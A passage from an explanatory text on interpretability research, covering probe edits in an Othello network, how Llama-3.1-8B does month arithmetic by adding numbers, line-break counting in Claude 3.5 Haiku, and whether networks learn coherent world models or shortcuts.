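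Here $L$ measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the target board $B'$. Steps like this would normally train the probe, but the intervention keeps the probe fixed and changes the activation.

4. The next layer runs on the edited activation. It may turn D5 black again, because other information in the network still reflects the original board. The researcher therefore repeats the edit after each of the remaining layers.
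5. The researcher compares the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the target board.

If the edit had no effect, the network would still predict the original three moves. That would count as four errors, because C6 is illegal on the target board and B5, D3 and F5 would be missing. No legal game can lead to this board, since Black's opening move has to capture a disc, so the network could not predict the right moves just by recalling similar games.

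Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable in a real game and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler edit, adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. The table gives the average number of wrong or missing moves per board.

| Edit | Errors after the edit | Errors without the edit |
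|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc changes colour | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc disappears | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The network's predictions switch almost completely to the moves that are legal on the edited board. Simply damaging the activations would not produce the right list of new moves. Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured the effect on the network's first choice. The squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal. The network therefore uses the decoded structure in its computation, and adding a single vector is enough to control that structure.

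### Months, circles and sums

The circle of months offers a similar test in models trained on ordinary text. Word embeddings have this circle too, so its presence alone proves nothing, but it would be convenient for calculation. If month number $m$ is at an angle of $30m$ degrees, moving $k$ months ahead is a rotation by $30k$ degrees. For example, August is at 240 degrees, and moving six months ahead adds 180. The total of 420 degrees is the same angle as 60 degrees, which is February.

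In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without specifying in advance which concepts to look for. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, grouped the learned features that point in similar directions, and examined the shape each group forms. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did arithmetic with days and months, and concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". GPT-2 has the circles but fails at the arithmetic, so a model can have them without using them for this task.

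Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came to a different conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B. The model correctly answers 82 percent of questions like "what month is six months after August?" when the interval is at most a year. They found that it adds six and eight to get fourteen, then converts fourteen to February, rather than using a rotation.

The researchers used patching to find where the model combines the starting month with the interval. They took one question about six months after October and another about two months after April, and copied only the part of the activation that encodes the starting month from the first into the second. If the model uses that part, it should now answer December, two months after October. Up to the middle of layer 18, this worked more than 95 percent of the time. Immediately after the small network in that layer, the success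 rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points and the result of the calculation became available, so the model had combined the month and the interval by that point.

If the model combined the two inputs by rotation, there should be a circle where it combines them. The token for the starting month has a circle in every layer. But the researchers could not reliably find one at the last token, where the calculation takes place, until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

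They then exchanged activations between questions about months and plain sums. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly without any edit. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60 percent of cases. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the copied activations produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the total to a month. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, copying the activation into a sum often produced the correct total, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases, the mistake came in converting the total to a month.

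There are circles in this mechanism, but they belong to numbers. The model encodes a sum $n$ as positions on several circles, with the angle

$$\theta_T=\frac{360^\circ\, n}{T}$$

on the circle with period $T$. For 14, the circle with period 10 gives 144 degrees, which identifies the last digit as 4, and the circle with period 2 shows that the number is even. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's total, that compute these positions for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums alike. When they steered the model by editing the circles directly, they had to scale up the change tenfold, which raises the usual worry about unnatural activations. Patching avoids most of that worry, because the copied values come from other prompts.

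The two studies may be compatible. Editing the circle at the word "August" would change which month enters the calculation, and therefore the answer, whether the model rotates or adds. The circle would then be a code for the starting month. Text statistics can account for such a code, and a word embedding contains the same one. The word embedding lacks the mechanism that converts the code to a number, adds to it, and converts the result back.

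### Counting towards the end of a line

Many texts have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts them well has to predict where each line ends. Suppose lines hold 40 characters, the current line has 35, and the next word has seven letters. The word doesn't fit, so the next token should be a line break. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out all three numbers.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens on the current line. As the count grows, the activation moves along a curve in a few dimensions. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Attention heads then "twist" this curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. Finally, the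 model arranges the estimates so that a flat boundary separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues checked this account with interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

A defender of continuity could explain part of this. A token's length never changes, so a static table could store it, and adding up the entries for a line would give the count. But other parts of the network have to restart the sum on every line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with a word the model has not yet written. The curve is useful only because of these steps.

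*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests how much the shape itself matters by adding small sets of extra weights to a model and training them in different ways. Training on line breaking left an average error of 4.6 characters. The error was 7.3 when the activations were trained to follow an ideal helix, a curve like a coiled spring, and 8.4 when they were trained to follow an evenly spaced straight line. The helix is therefore a better target than the line, but matching it more closely is not what makes a model good at the task. Over counts from 20 to 300, R² for the fit to the helix was 0.34 in the model trained on the helix and 0.19 in the more accurate model trained on the task.

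The researchers also zeroed the part of the layer 5 activation that contains the helix. This had little effect within the main range of line widths, but the error grew as the lines became wider. The model evidently has other ways to place the break in ordinary cases, so its dependence on the helix varies with the text.

### Vector arithmetic inside the network

There is evidence for continuity in that language models sometimes use the same arithmetic that made word2vec famous. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines how models recall relations such as the one between a country and its capital. In a key step, the feedforward network in one of the later layers adds a vector that turns a representation of Poland into one of Warsaw, as in word2vec's capital-city analogies.

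Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, examined a slightly more general operation. If $s$ is the activation for a subject, such as a country, and $o$ is the representation from which the model produces the answer, they approximated the model's calculation as

$$o\approx Ws+b$$

Word arithmetic is the special case in which $W$ leaves $s$ unchanged and $b$ is the difference between a capital and its country. The approximation works well for some relations, while for many others the model gives correct answers that no such formula reproduces. The formula also suggests a causal test, which *More than Correlation* mentions as a forerunner of its own. To replace the answer $o$ with another answer $o'$, one can run the formula backwards and change the subject by

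$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o'-o)$$

If the formula describes what the model does, the model should now give the other answer.

These findings support the view that language models share a mechanism with word embeddings as well as a structure. A language model that names Warsaw by adding a vector uses the kind of regularity that co-occurrence statistics produce in word embeddings. But with word2vec, a person chooses the three words, does the subtraction and looks up the nearest neighbour, whereas the language model has to select the right relation from the prompt and apply it itself. Merullo and colleagues also found that the model uses this mechanism only for answers it retrieves from its training, and does something else when the answer is in the prompt. This fits the evidence that language models differ most from word embeddings in the information they hold about the current text.

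### A coherent model or a collection of shortcuts

Even if a network uses an internal structure, it may not have a coherent model of anything. It might rely on hundreds of separate rules of thumb, each of which works in most situations. Probes would then find something like a map, and editing that map would change the output, but the rules would contradict one another in unusual cases.

Vafa and colleagues made this objection in 2024 about the taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues later examined. The model's routes implied impossible streets, and it performed badly when forced to take detours. Beckmann and colleagues found interference between the signals for different intersections, which explains the errors but doesn't remove them. The model still fails on unusual routes, whether the map is missing or the interference obscures it. Vafa and colleagues test whether behaviour is consistent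 in all situations, while Beckmann and colleagues test what the network computes in the situations it was trained for.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which Vafa and others published in 2025, extends the objection to physics. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, and it did this accurately. They then adapted it to related tasks, such as predicting the force on a planet. In Newton's theory the force is

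$$F=\frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

where $M$ and $m$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. A network that had learned this law should find the new task easy. Instead, the transformer failed to apply Newtonian mechanics, and it behaved as if it had learned shortcuts specific to its first task.

This is good evidence that the network lacks a Newtonian model of orbits, but weaker evidence that it has no coherent model at all. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton formulated the law of gravitation. The experiment also depends on further training, which can fail to build on a structure that the network already uses. In Park's experiments with cities, some kinds of further training failed to add new cities to a coherent map.

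The Othello network shows that a network can have both a model of the board and shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues expected it to compute the board first and then the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, however, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, few of the empty squares are illegal to play, so a simpler rule may be enough. The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game. It is unclear whether the shortcut is the cause or the result of the network no longer representing the board accurately. Yet editing the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

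In Othello, moreover, a large collection of local rules could count as a coherent model. Whether a move is legal depends only on the straight lines of discs that start from the square being played, so a network that applied a separate rule to each line would be following the rules of the game. In geography, by contrast, local rules about neighbouring cities don't give the distances between all the others. Success in Othello is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model's geographical knowledge is more than a collection of associations.

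### From games to ordinary text

The clearest intervention results come from networks trained only on a game or a set of taxi routes, where nearly every prediction depends on the board or the taxi's position. Predicting ordinary prose depends much less on a map, so a language model that has one may not use it.

The evidence that general language models use these structures is strongest where predicting the text requires an exact answer, as with months and line breaks. It is weakest for places and dates, even though the dispute began with them.

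The months are also a case where a finding from small models doesn't carry over to a large one. Small transformers trained only on clock-like arithmetic, in which the numbers start again after a fixed maximum, calculated on circles. Llama-3.1-8B instead reuses its ability to add ordinary numbers when it calculates with months, weekdays and hours, although Feucht and colleagues describe calculating on the circle as a natural hypothesis for a large language model that has a circle of months. The model failed when they asked it to do the clock-like arithmetic explicitly, with 7, 12 or 24 as the maximum.
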